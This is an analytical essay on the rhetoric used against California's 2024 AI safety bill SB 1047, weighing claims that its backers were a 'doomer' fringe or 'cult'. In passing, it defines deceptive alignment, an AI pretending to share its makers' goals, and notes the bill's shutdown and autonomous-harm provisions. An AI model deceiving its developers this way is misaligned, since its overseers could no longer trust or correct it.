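# "Doomer" and "cult" rhetoric in the 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047

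## The bill and the fight over it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February, both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California lawmakers considered dozens of AI bills that year, and according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), none drew more disdain from big technology companies, startup founders and investors. Many of their objections were about cost, legal liability and the future of freely downloadable models. Some opponents also attacked the people behind the bill and portrayed it as the product of an apocalyptic fringe that expects AI to wipe out humanity.

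The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), regulated developers of "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, with a separate rule for costly fine-tuning (further training) of such a model. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included tests. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered the same level of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the act would be a serious crime when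 committed by a person, and other harms of similar gravity. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, the state's Attorney General could have sued, and employees who reported dangers would have been protected from retaliation. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, the February announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described a model at the threshold as far more powerful than any then in existence.

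### From SB 294 to the veto

Wiener had first proposed the idea in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the legislature intends to do and is used to collect comments, but cannot yet move through the normal process. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, outlined most of the later bill: safety tests for the most advanced models, disclosure of the developer's plans to the state, liability for foreseeable harm, and CalCompute. The office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, works on keeping advanced AI under human control.

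The 2024 dates and votes in this table follow the legislature's history of the bill, which the tracking site FastDemocracy copies in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date (2024) | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April to 16 May | Three Senate committees approve it | 9–0, 11–0, 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
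| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 8–0 |
| 21 June | Y Combinator publishes its open letter | |
| Late June | Andreessen Horowitz publishes its open letter | |
| 1 July | Wiener answers both firms | |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, with large amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
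| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

By 18 June, four committees and one full chamber had voted on the bill, and only one legislator had voted no. The next no vote came on 2 July, eleven days after Y Combinator's letter, and more followed. The timing is consistent with the campaign having had an effect but doesn't establish one, because Meta was also writing to Wiener in June and the later votes were cast mostly by different legislators.

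More than 140 AI startup founders signed the Y Combinator letter, according to a Politico newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024); The Markup put the number at more than 130. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz used "Little Tech" to describe startups as a political interest separate from the large companies. The correspondence that followed was polite. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) objected to the firms' letters, podcasts, posts and website, but called both firms respected and talented organisations. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August, in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that it was confident Wiener meant to protect Californians, "a laudable goal", but said his bill would fail to do so. The debate outside the letters was less polite, and Wiener told the Fortune reporter Goldman (2024), in *California AI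 bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

In August Wiener made concessions, including dropping a proposed state division for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and replacing the standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote on the bill again.

Published accounts of those last two votes disagree. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour and 16 against, and the legislature's history gives 30–9 for the Senate. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave the Assembly count as 49–15 on the day of the vote, and the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the Senate count as 29–9 a day later. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill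 passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9 in the Assembly, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reported 41–7. The most likely explanation is procedural, since a vote can stay open "on call" while members add or change their votes, according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. Reporters may well have written down the Assembly count when the bill reached 41 votes, a majority in that chamber.

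Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. By the official figures, the bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

### Who was who

Wiener was the bill's author, and three outside organisations sponsored it. In Congress, the "sponsor" is the legislator whose name is on the bill. In California, that legislator is called the author, and a sponsor is whoever brought them the idea or the wording (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). The California State Senate defines a sponsor as the person or group that "develops a measure and advocates its passage". So there was nothing irregular about an AI safety group sponsoring a bill on AI safety. But the role is substantial, so questions about a sponsor's outlook are fair.

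Wiener, a Democrat, represented San Francisco, including the district where Y Combinator has its offices, and had earlier written the state's net neutrality law. The city's voters elected him to Congress in November 2026 (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). The bill had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth movement for safe and equitable AI. Economic Security California campaigns on economic power, and its director, Teri Olle, argued for the bill mainly as a check on a market that a handful of corporations dominate.

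The bill's opponents included Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, and Y Combinator, the startup incubator that helped launch Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash. The large AI companies were divided. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against the bill, OpenAI came out against it in August, and Anthropic offered its support if Wiener amended the text, then gave a guarded endorsement once he had. Newsom, a Democrat with a large AI industry in his state, took no public position for most of the year. The Markup reported that at a symposium in May he said California had "an obligation to lead" and also warned lawmakers not to "chase a shiny object".

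### Doomers, accelerationists and effective altruists

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, which is far more severe than an ordinary catastrophe. An attack that did $500 million of damage would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047, but it would not have been close to existential.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some of its donors decided that reducing the risk from AI was one of them. Goldman notes that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to the movement, funds the Center for AI Safety. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it.

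In its plain sense, "doomer" means someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people do think this, including some who are prominent in the field. AI researchers share personal estimates of the danger, half-jokingly called "p(doom)", and some whose estimates are high accept the label without much fuss. Others take it to imply that they were gloomy before they had arguments, and that they have given up. People who spend their working lives trying to prevent a disaster, and who expect wonderful things from AI if it goes well, have reason to resent that. The word is also imprecise, since it is applied both to people who put the chance of extinction at 5% and to people who put it at 95%.

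The label "doomer" fits Daniel Kokotajlo in the plain sense, but it can mislead people about why he supported SB 1047. He left OpenAI in 2024, accused it of recklessness, and believes that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. But he told The Markup that he supported the bill for its whistleblower protections and its steps towards transparency and democratic governance, which a person can value without having any opinion about extinction.

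Opponents of the bill had their own name for themselves. The newsletter From the New World, which campaigned against SB 1047, advertised gatherings called "AI Bloomers", apparently a play on "doomers". Goldman points out that the dispute was not simply between doomers and accelerationists, and two critics of the bill she interviewed did not seem to oppose most limits on AI. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, criticised the drafting but thought the aim of making developers accountable was in line with his organisation's own positions. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, opposed SB 1047 but told her he would love to see rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography.

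### What the accusation would have to show

"Apocalyptic fringe" is shorthand for several accusations that require different proof. "Effective altruist" is a claim about affiliation, which grants and job histories can largely settle. "Doomer" is a claim about belief. "Science fiction" is a claim about the harms themselves, and its truth does not depend on who fears them. "Cult" is the gravest because it alleges that a group holds its beliefs out of loyalty and shuts out correction. Proof that a sponsor took money from an effective altruist donor does not establish this.

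The description as a whole would be fair only if the bill's backers feared the end of humanity and supported the bill in large part for that reason. The relevant evidence is what they published, who paid them, and how much of the coalition they made up. Some of it was always public. The official analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

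The view would also have to be fringe, and whether it is may depend on whom one asks. Surveys of AI researchers can help establish whether it is marginal among people who know the technology, and polls can help establish whether the public finds the bill or its premises strange. The 32–1 Senate vote shows that the bill was not marginal in Sacramento. The vote is much weaker evidence about the belief, since a senator can support testing whether AI models could help someone make bioweapons without thinking about extinction.

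Even if the description is fair, it does not follow that the bill was bad, because a rule on safety testing has the same effects whoever proposed it. Opponents need a further premise. One possibility is that the belief is built into the text, so that some duties make sense only to a reader who already expects a rogue superintelligence. Reading the bill can settle that. Another is that the harms are imaginary and all the money spent on compliance is wasted. Experts can judge that, but tests of what AI models can do would be better evidence.

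A subtler argument is that legislators cannot test frontier models themselves and rely on a bill's sponsors for the facts, so a sponsor with a distorted view of the danger could pass it on to them. This seems the best reason to ask who was behind SB 1047. The argument is weaker where people with no stake in the sponsors' worldview examined the same risks and reached similar conclusions.

From 2027, a state agency could have reset the amount of computing power that makes a model "covered". Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, complained to Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down". If zealots had captured the agency, their beliefs could have affected which models the law covered. The final text limited that danger because the statute itself set a minimum training cost of $100 million, adjusted only for inflation, and the agency could not lower it.

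Newsom's veto message is narrower evidence. His opinion alone decided the matter, but the message gives the objections he was willing to state publicly, and he may have had other reasons.

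## What Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator said

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) that the fear of AI had turned into a cult. The essay ran on a16z's website eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Andreessen wrote it for the general public, and much of it is about the good he expects AI to do. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described it on 6 June 2023 as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words.

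Andreessen's cult passage comes in his answer to the first of five risks, that AI will kill everyone. He first argues that this fear is a category error because AI is code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then complains that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how anyone would know that the danger was near. After making these arguments, he turns to the believers' motives. He says he wouldn't normally do this, but makes an exception because he considers their position extreme and thinks it "is already calling for physical violence". He says the measures they want include airstrikes on data centres.

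Andreessen gave three explanations for why people warn about AI risk. Some people who build AI play up its dangers, he wrote, because that makes their own work seem important. Others, such as professional AI safety researchers, "are paid to be doomers". And AI risk "has developed into a cult", which had attracted "some actual industry experts and a not small number of wealthy donors". To show that it was a "millenarian apocalypse cult", he copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and added his own examples in brackets. He gave the arrival of AI as the coming transformation of society, AI bans and airstrikes as the dramatic events that might change the world, and having been right all along as the believers' reward. He wrote that cults are fun to hear about, but that "their extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society".

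He gave little evidence for this accusation against people. The definition is loose enough to fit him too, at least partly, since it begins with the belief that a fundamental transformation is coming, and he thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. A cult differs from a movement that is merely wrong in how it treats its members and anyone who disagrees. He offered only the phrase "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs" about that treatment, then described the beliefs but not the behaviour. His complaint about testable hypotheses is much better. It is a fair challenge to anyone who confidently predicts extinction, and it doesn't need the word "cult". But it is an odd objection to a bill like SB 1047, because testing a model is one way to find out whether it is getting into what he called a "danger zone".

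Andreessen also applied the economic idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban because they believed drink was destroying society, while bootleggers made a fortune because it removed their legal competitors. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe in existential risk from AI ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut out startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison in July 2023 on a podcast his firm sponsors.

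Andreessen's scheme of Baptists and bootleggers doesn't require anyone to be lying, and he allowed that the Baptists might be right. But he wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, which leaves very few people whose warnings he would have to take at face value. The scheme also fits SB 1047 badly. If the bill had favored the largest AI companies, they would probably have supported it, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it.

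### June 2024

In the podcast *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris 2024), which a16z posted on 6 June, general partner Anjney Midha and editor Derrick Harris told "the tech community" that the bill had attracted little attention until the Senate passed it. They asked listeners to read the bill and spread the word. The firm published an edited version of the conversation on 19 June.

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety". He called the safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical" and said it was "highly unlikely" that AI models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, or become Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

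Those claims have different implications. If a danger doesn't exist, any money spent guarding against it is wasted. If it is highly unlikely but could kill a great many people, some precautions may be well worth the money, depending on how unlikely it is and how much they cost. Midha didn't settle on either claim. He also left out people who use a model to build weapons or attack infrastructure, which the bill covered. He granted that AI might let bad actors increase "the speed and scale of their attacks", but he was referring to targeted phishing emails, deepfakes and misinformation. SB 1047 also covered models that act on their own, and Skynet is relevant only to that part of the bill.

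Most of the Q&A was about the bill, though. Midha argued that the computing threshold would soon catch ordinary models as the technology became cheaper, and that nobody had defined which costs counted towards the $100 million. He compared the liability rules to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car the driver had modified. He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", a short form of Andreessen's bootlegger argument. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" instead, along with penalties for malicious users, more spending on AI for defence, and faster open-source development. He didn't use the words "cult" or "doomer", and he said nothing about effective altruism. He directed his criticism at the legislators, who he thought should have sat down with startup founders first.

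Y Combinator's letter followed on 21 June and was the incubator's first public statement on the bill. According to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, it was addressed to two Assembly committee chairs, Ash Kalra of Judiciary and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of Privacy. The founders wrote that the bill "could gravely harm California’s ability to retain its AI talent". They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", a claim that Wiener called false. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) led with two other complaints, that the bill would hamper open-source AI and undermine competition.

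In the passages that Wiener and reporters quoted, the founders wrote about the bill and how it would affect them, not about who was behind it. They asked for a balanced approach that "protects society from potential harm" without burdening AI more than earlier technologies, and they didn't dismiss the dangers as "entirely non-existent concerns".

Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter opposing SB 1047 a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* described Y Combinator as the author and noted that the signatories included healthcare and finance firms. Both accounts may be true, since an incubator can draft a letter that its founders are eager to sign. Lowe portrayed the bill's opponents as small companies with a grievance and did not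 mention its supporters.

Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter about a week before Wiener's reply of 1 July. It also put up a campaign website, which From the New World called an "opposition landing site". Goldman reported that the letter argued the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses. In September, a petition to Newsom, *Open Letter*, repeated that wording almost word for word. Its more than 200 signatories included Angela Strange and Jack Soslow, both partners at a16z, and Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm. The petition asked for regulation "grounded in evidence", which a suspicious reader could take as criticism of the bill's premises, but it attacked no one.

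Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post on X listing organisations that supported SB 1047 and had links to effective altruism (EA). Some of them were funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Goldman reported the reply on 15 July, describing it as recent and calling it "a dismissive swipe".

Tan's remark was dismissive but narrow. It was only about affiliation and responded to a list of affiliations, so its accuracy depends on whether the list was right. He didn't say that effective altruists were a cult, that they expected the end of the world, or that the bill was bad because they liked it. He presumably expected his followers to fill in something like that themselves, since the joke only works for people who already have a low opinion of the movement.

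### Who was consulted

Midha said it was hard to overstate how "blindsided" startups, founders and investors felt. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, quotes a16z making a stronger claim, that Wiener's bill lacked "serious collaboration from AI’s expert developers, investors or researchers". This implied that the bill's drafters didn't understand the technology and hadn't asked anyone who did.

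Wiener answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that Y Combinator was "among the very first stakeholders" he had approached in 2023, while collecting comments on the outline. He was still waiting for its detailed feedback. He said Andreessen Horowitz had become involved later, and he thanked the firm and its founders for many substantive points. He described "hundreds of conversations" with supporters and critics, including startup founders, large companies, academics and open-source advocates. He also asked both firms for specific proposals, which he said neither had sent.

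This is Wiener's account, but he gave it in an open letter to Y Combinator, which could easily have contradicted him if he had made up the approach. His account makes it hard to accept that Y Combinator itself was "blindsided". Founders who don't follow California's legislature may still have been surprised in June, and Midha was speaking about them too.

The claim about researchers is even weaker. Lovely notes that Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who developed some of the field's leading benchmarks, contributed to the bill. Wiener's office had already consulted the Alignment Research Center by then. Lovely also cites the support of more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies, but that support came later and isn't evidence of who helped write the bill. Hendrycks also runs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill. His involvement refutes the charge that no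 expert took part, but not the milder charge that the most influential experts already agreed with one another.

Andrew Ng was among the critics who were consulted but remained dissatisfied. He told Goldman that he had given Wiener feedback. "He didn’t say much during our call," Ng said, and he didn't think the later changes had dealt with his concerns. Wiener told her that he had adopted some of the industry's suggestions and rejected others. By then the two sides probably disagreed mainly about how much influence the industry should have had, and "serious collaboration" is vague enough that each could still believe it was right.

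### The letter of 2 August

Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed the firm's reply to Wiener, which runs to fourteen pages with footnotes to case law. In it, a16z (2024) argued that SB 1047 would violate the US Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce, that its main terms were too vague, and that the threat of perjury charges would frighten developers. The firm asked Wiener to take the concerns of entrepreneurs, experts and academics into account. The reply doesn't mention effective altruism or use the words "cult" or "doomer".

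Its treatment of the risk is quite different from Midha's. The firm said the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or bioweapons, or to carry out large cyberattacks. It thus accepted that these harms are worth preventing but disputed whether AI developers need new duties to prevent them. This objection is more serious than Skynet, but it is incomplete because criminal law mostly deals with the person who builds the weapon, while SB 1047 was about the precautions a developer should take before anyone tries.

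a16z also objected to Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers". His letter hadn't used that word, but it had called Y Combinator's warning about jail "a scare tactic", so the firm had some reason to feel accused. Both sides were by now complaining that the other was spreading fear, one about AI and the other about the bill.

### Letters and posts

The table sorts the statements by what they were mainly about.

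| Date | Speaker | Audience | Mainly about | Characteristic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | Andreessen, essay | General public | The risk and the people | "millenarian apocalypse cult" |
| 19 June 2024 | Midha, Q&A | Founders and engineers | The bill and the risk | "largely science fiction and theoretical" |
| 21 June 2024 | Y Combinator and startup founders, letter | Two Assembly committee chairs | The bill | "gravely harm" |
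| About 24 June 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, open letter | General public | The bill | "stifle open-source AI development" |
| By 15 July 2024 | Tan, post on X | His followers | The people | "EA just doing EA things" |
| 2 August 2024 | a16z, letter | Wiener | The bill | "unproven and arbitrary burdens" |

The firms were more careful in their letters to legislators than elsewhere. In the letters, they wrote about costs, vague wording and open source. Midha ridiculed the danger when talking to the industry, and Tan made fun of the bill's supporters when talking to his followers. This difference is to be expected because the firms needed votes, and a committee chair who had just approved the bill would probably not like being told that it came from a fringe. But a single post by Tan is weak evidence of a pattern, and it would be a mistake to treat it as Y Combinator's considered position.

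No 2024 statement has turned up in which either firm called the backers of SB 1047 a cult. A partner may have done so, since podcasts and posts are much harder to search than letters. Wiener's response is some evidence that the firms didn't, because he complained about their podcasts and social media posts as well as their letters, and every falsehood he listed was about the contents of the bill. He could have objected then if the firms had been calling his sponsors cultists. Quoting Andreessen's "cult" line as a comment on SB 1047 gets the date wrong, but the line is reasonable evidence of what Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder thought of people who held fears about AI.

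### Casado after the veto

According to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024), Martin Casado, another general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was a "particularly forceful voice" against the bill. Lovely reports that Casado had already retracted a claim the firm made in a November 2023 open letter to President Biden, that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing how an AI model reaches its outputs, had been "resolved". According to Lovely, a Google DeepMind researcher who leads work on that problem called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". The claim matters because people have more reason to be cautious about a model if they can't see how it works.

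At a Fortune event on 10 December 2024, Casado criticized SB 1047 itself rather than its backers. He called it the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals that American lawmakers had considered in the past year, because it made developers liable. He was less absolute than Midha had been in June, saying that developer liability was "maybe" worth having for AI but would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

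Casado also said that he was tired of seeing venture capitalists lead the debate and hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on. "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," Brice quotes him as saying. He admitted that he had been driving it on SB 1047, and said that a venture capitalist is clearly biased. He had little to lose by saying so ten weeks after the veto, but it was accurate. In its August letter, the firm had told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Andreessen had advised readers in 2023 to discount the warnings of people who are paid to worry about AI, and Casado applied much the same rule to investors.

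## What allied founders and writers said

Unlike either firm, the AI policy writer Dean Ball published the full argument that SB 1047 came from a fringe. His *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* appeared in the technology publication Pirate Wires in August 2024, after Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill and before the Assembly voted on it.

He first complained that, under the bill, unelected officials would write vague guidelines and developers would be liable for crimes that other people committed with their models, which would slowly kill open-source AI at the frontier. He then said that none of this should surprise anyone, because the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" and many effective altruists regard open-source AI as a threat to all life on Earth.

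Ball tried to explain why Wiener, who wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress, would side with a small group of advocates against so many of his own constituents. Academics, venture capitalists, startup founders, big technology companies and senior Democrats in Congress all opposed the bill. Ball argued that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years through the pro-housing movement, which Wiener championed and effective altruist donors helped to fund. He added that California's legislators see themselves as regulators for the whole country. He called their aim a "Sacramento Effect", after the way companies around the world end up following rules made in Brussels.

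In Ball's account, politicians felt they had to do something after ChatGPT appeared but didn't know what. The groups with proposals ready were mostly led by "doomers", and legislators listened to them because "they were the only ones who showed up". In Washington, other experts soon caught up. The US Senate held forums with more than 150 participants, including the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Ball counts as a doomer, and Andrew Ng, whom he doesn't. In May 2024 the Senate's working group largely advised against rushing into onerous regulation. Ball saw no such correction in Sacramento.

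He wrote that the advocates "occupy a parallel universe". They had worried about AI for decades and built a worldview on ideas like deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals, and the intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. In his view, their nonprofits and publications had become "a kind of doomer echo chamber". He also thought they wanted power, quoting an OpenAI employee who had called the community "structurally power-seeking" and pointing out that people who help write a law are often well placed to get jobs enforcing it.

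Ball overstates some of this. The opposition was broad, but "almost all other relevant parties" leaves out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, whom Ball mentions only as lending the advocates credibility. The "power-seeking" quotation also fits badly with the claim of an echo chamber, since the employee published it on LessWrong, a website that Ball describes as full of effective altruists. Wiener's old ties to these people over housing don't show that he took his views on AI from them.

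A supporter of the bill gave better evidence for Ball's point than Ball did. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post written after the veto, says that the blogger's ex-girlfriend once explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it to heart and began thinking about how he could help. The post also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. Wiener does seem to have listened to a fairly small social circle early on.

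### Chau, Reason and Jeffries

Brian Chau, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for the Future and writes the newsletter From the New World, was much harsher than Ball. In the newsletter's *Block SB 1047*, published after the Senate vote in May, he called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization" that thinks AI research is likely to lead to human extinction. In the next sentence, which begins with "Consequently", he concluded that the bill "is designed to harm AI research itself". This is a pure argument from origin, because he infers the bill's purpose from its sponsor's beliefs without citing a clause.

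Elsewhere in the same essay, Chau does cite the bill's text. He argued that if an AI model wrote a harmless introductory email and a criminal added a link to malware, the developer could be liable, because the bill's definition of a "derivative model" included a model combined with other software. He may have been wrong about the law, but a reader can check the claim without knowing who sponsored the bill.

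In August Chau quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, would hurt open-source developers, relied on arbitrary thresholds, and addressed dangers that are the federal government's responsibility. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he then offered to take what she had implied and "make it explicit", writing that the bill served the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of its sponsor. Lofgren's statement did not mention billionaires or doomers, and someone could accept all four of her objections and still worry about extinction.

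Chau conceded that Wiener's amendments had "genuinely improved" the bill, mainly on criminal liability. He also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had overstated the changes when it announced the "elimination" of the Frontier Model Division, since the amended bill created a Board of Frontier Models. He exaggerated in saying that only the name had changed, but a state body kept the power to reset the computing threshold.

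By the autumn he was arguing that supporters had dropped the "original sci-fi logic" of effective altruism and recast SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism. From the New World presents this as a retreat after lawmakers elsewhere lost interest in extinction risk. But Goldman had already described SB 1047 in mid-July as a bill about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and she reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had told Bloomberg it was about national security. Supporters may well still have talked more about terrorism as the fight went on.

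*The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, compared SB 1047 with a federal proposal from a different group, the Center for AI Policy, that would have let one official shut down the frontier AI industry for six months. The article acknowledged that SB 1047 was milder and used variations of "reasonable" more than 30 times. But it treated the mildness as a disguise, saying that Wiener and his co-authors "have hidden their authoritarianism" in vague language. "Reasonable" is one of the most ordinary words in liability law. No draft of the bill could have answered this argument, because it treated both harsh and mild wording as evidence of extremism.

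Daniel Jeffries, the startup founder, reasoned about Hendrycks in much the same way. In a long post on X on 26 May, he called Hendrycks "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". Jeffries wrote that Hendrycks put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 80%, and that this made plain the bill's "true intentions", which were to confine advanced AI to a few supervised companies, destroy open source, and hold liability over developers forever. Jeffries acknowledged that Hendrycks thought a sudden runaway in AI's abilities was unlikely, and enjoyed what he took to be Hendrycks's dig at people who had read too much science fiction. Yet he treated this moderation as evidence that Hendrycks was good at "masking his intentions".

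Jeffries also read the bill closely in the same post. He quoted its definition of a full shutdown, which at that point covered "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the possession of "a person" rather than the developer. No one who lets the public download a model can switch off every copy, so he concluded that the clause would amount to a ban on advanced open-source AI.

Wiener could not change what Jeffries believed Wiener and Hendrycks secretly wanted, but he had amended the clause by 1 July. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he wrote that he had never intended the duty to cover models outside a developer's control, and that an amendment now made this "crystal clear".

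Jeffries limited his criticism to the bill's substance when he talked to Goldman in July. He objected to "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim" and wanted lawmakers to regulate uses of AI instead, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scams that clone a relative's voice. He said he had read every version of the bill and its essence hadn't changed.

Most founders who wrote to Newsom in September also argued about the bill's substance. The comments under the *Open Letter* are largely about open source, unclear duties and companies leaving California. Cole Roberts, whose startup works in healthcare, said it couldn't operate without open-source models. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, said his company had begun moving its offices out of the state. Guillaume Verdon, best known for starting the accelerationist movement "e/acc", complained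 that regulatory ambiguity would paralyse small startups. Even Chau only asked the governor to protect open research and development. A few signatories did attack people, including one who asked Newsom to ignore "these doomsayers who have no evidence" and an investor who complained of "dogmatic thought leaders" who live by inspiring fear.

No 2024 post has turned up in which a founder called the bill's sponsors a cult. Chau's "extremist organization" comes closest. Ball, Chau and Jeffries all wrote "doomer", and Ball and Chau emphasized effective altruism, but neither is the same as calling the sponsors a cult. The phrase "science fiction" is also easy to misread. Chau quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this". Stanley was expressing amazement that the bill existed, and he went on to ask for a narrower one about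 near-term harms.

### Arguing from a bill's origin

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. A bill isn't quite a claim, though, and knowing who wrote one should sometimes change how people read it.

Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup whose safety tools might help companies comply with the bill. Hendrycks then announced that he would divest, and Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on the bill and was not designing products for its audits. His stake was a good reason to check the audit requirement for favours to the company, but it had no bearing on whether companies should protect whistleblowers. Giving up the stake also did not change the wording of the audit requirement.

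Missing expertise is harder to detect, because readers can judge what a bill says more easily than they can notice what its drafters never considered. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that the drafters seemed to picture large companies building models for their own products, but that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models, and scientists depend on them. People from one part of the AI field could easily overlook that. Drafters can fix such omissions by asking people from other parts of the field, and Jernite's objection was useful because it identified a specific one.

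Ball's most persuasive argument is that the advice was unrepresentative, since legislators who hear from only one network may mistake its assumptions for the consensus of the field. Chau gave a similar history, writing that mainstream academics and industry had little reason to approach legislators before SB 1047 existed. But both men were describing rivals who were absent, not rivals who had been excluded. Wiener said Y Combinator was among those he had asked for advice early on. One-sided advice could explain a lopsided first draft, but it poorly explains the text of late August, because by then the critics on Ball's own list had been objecting for months and Wiener had rewritten parts of the bill.

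The critics' best case is that nobody could fully know in advance what SB 1047 would require. Officials and judges would have decided later what counted as reasonable, and if the officials came from the sponsors' network, the sponsors' beliefs would have shaped how the law was applied. Ball noted that one sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, had proposed stringent rules earlier in 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. It was fair to ask whether SB 1047 was meant as a first step toward stricter rules.

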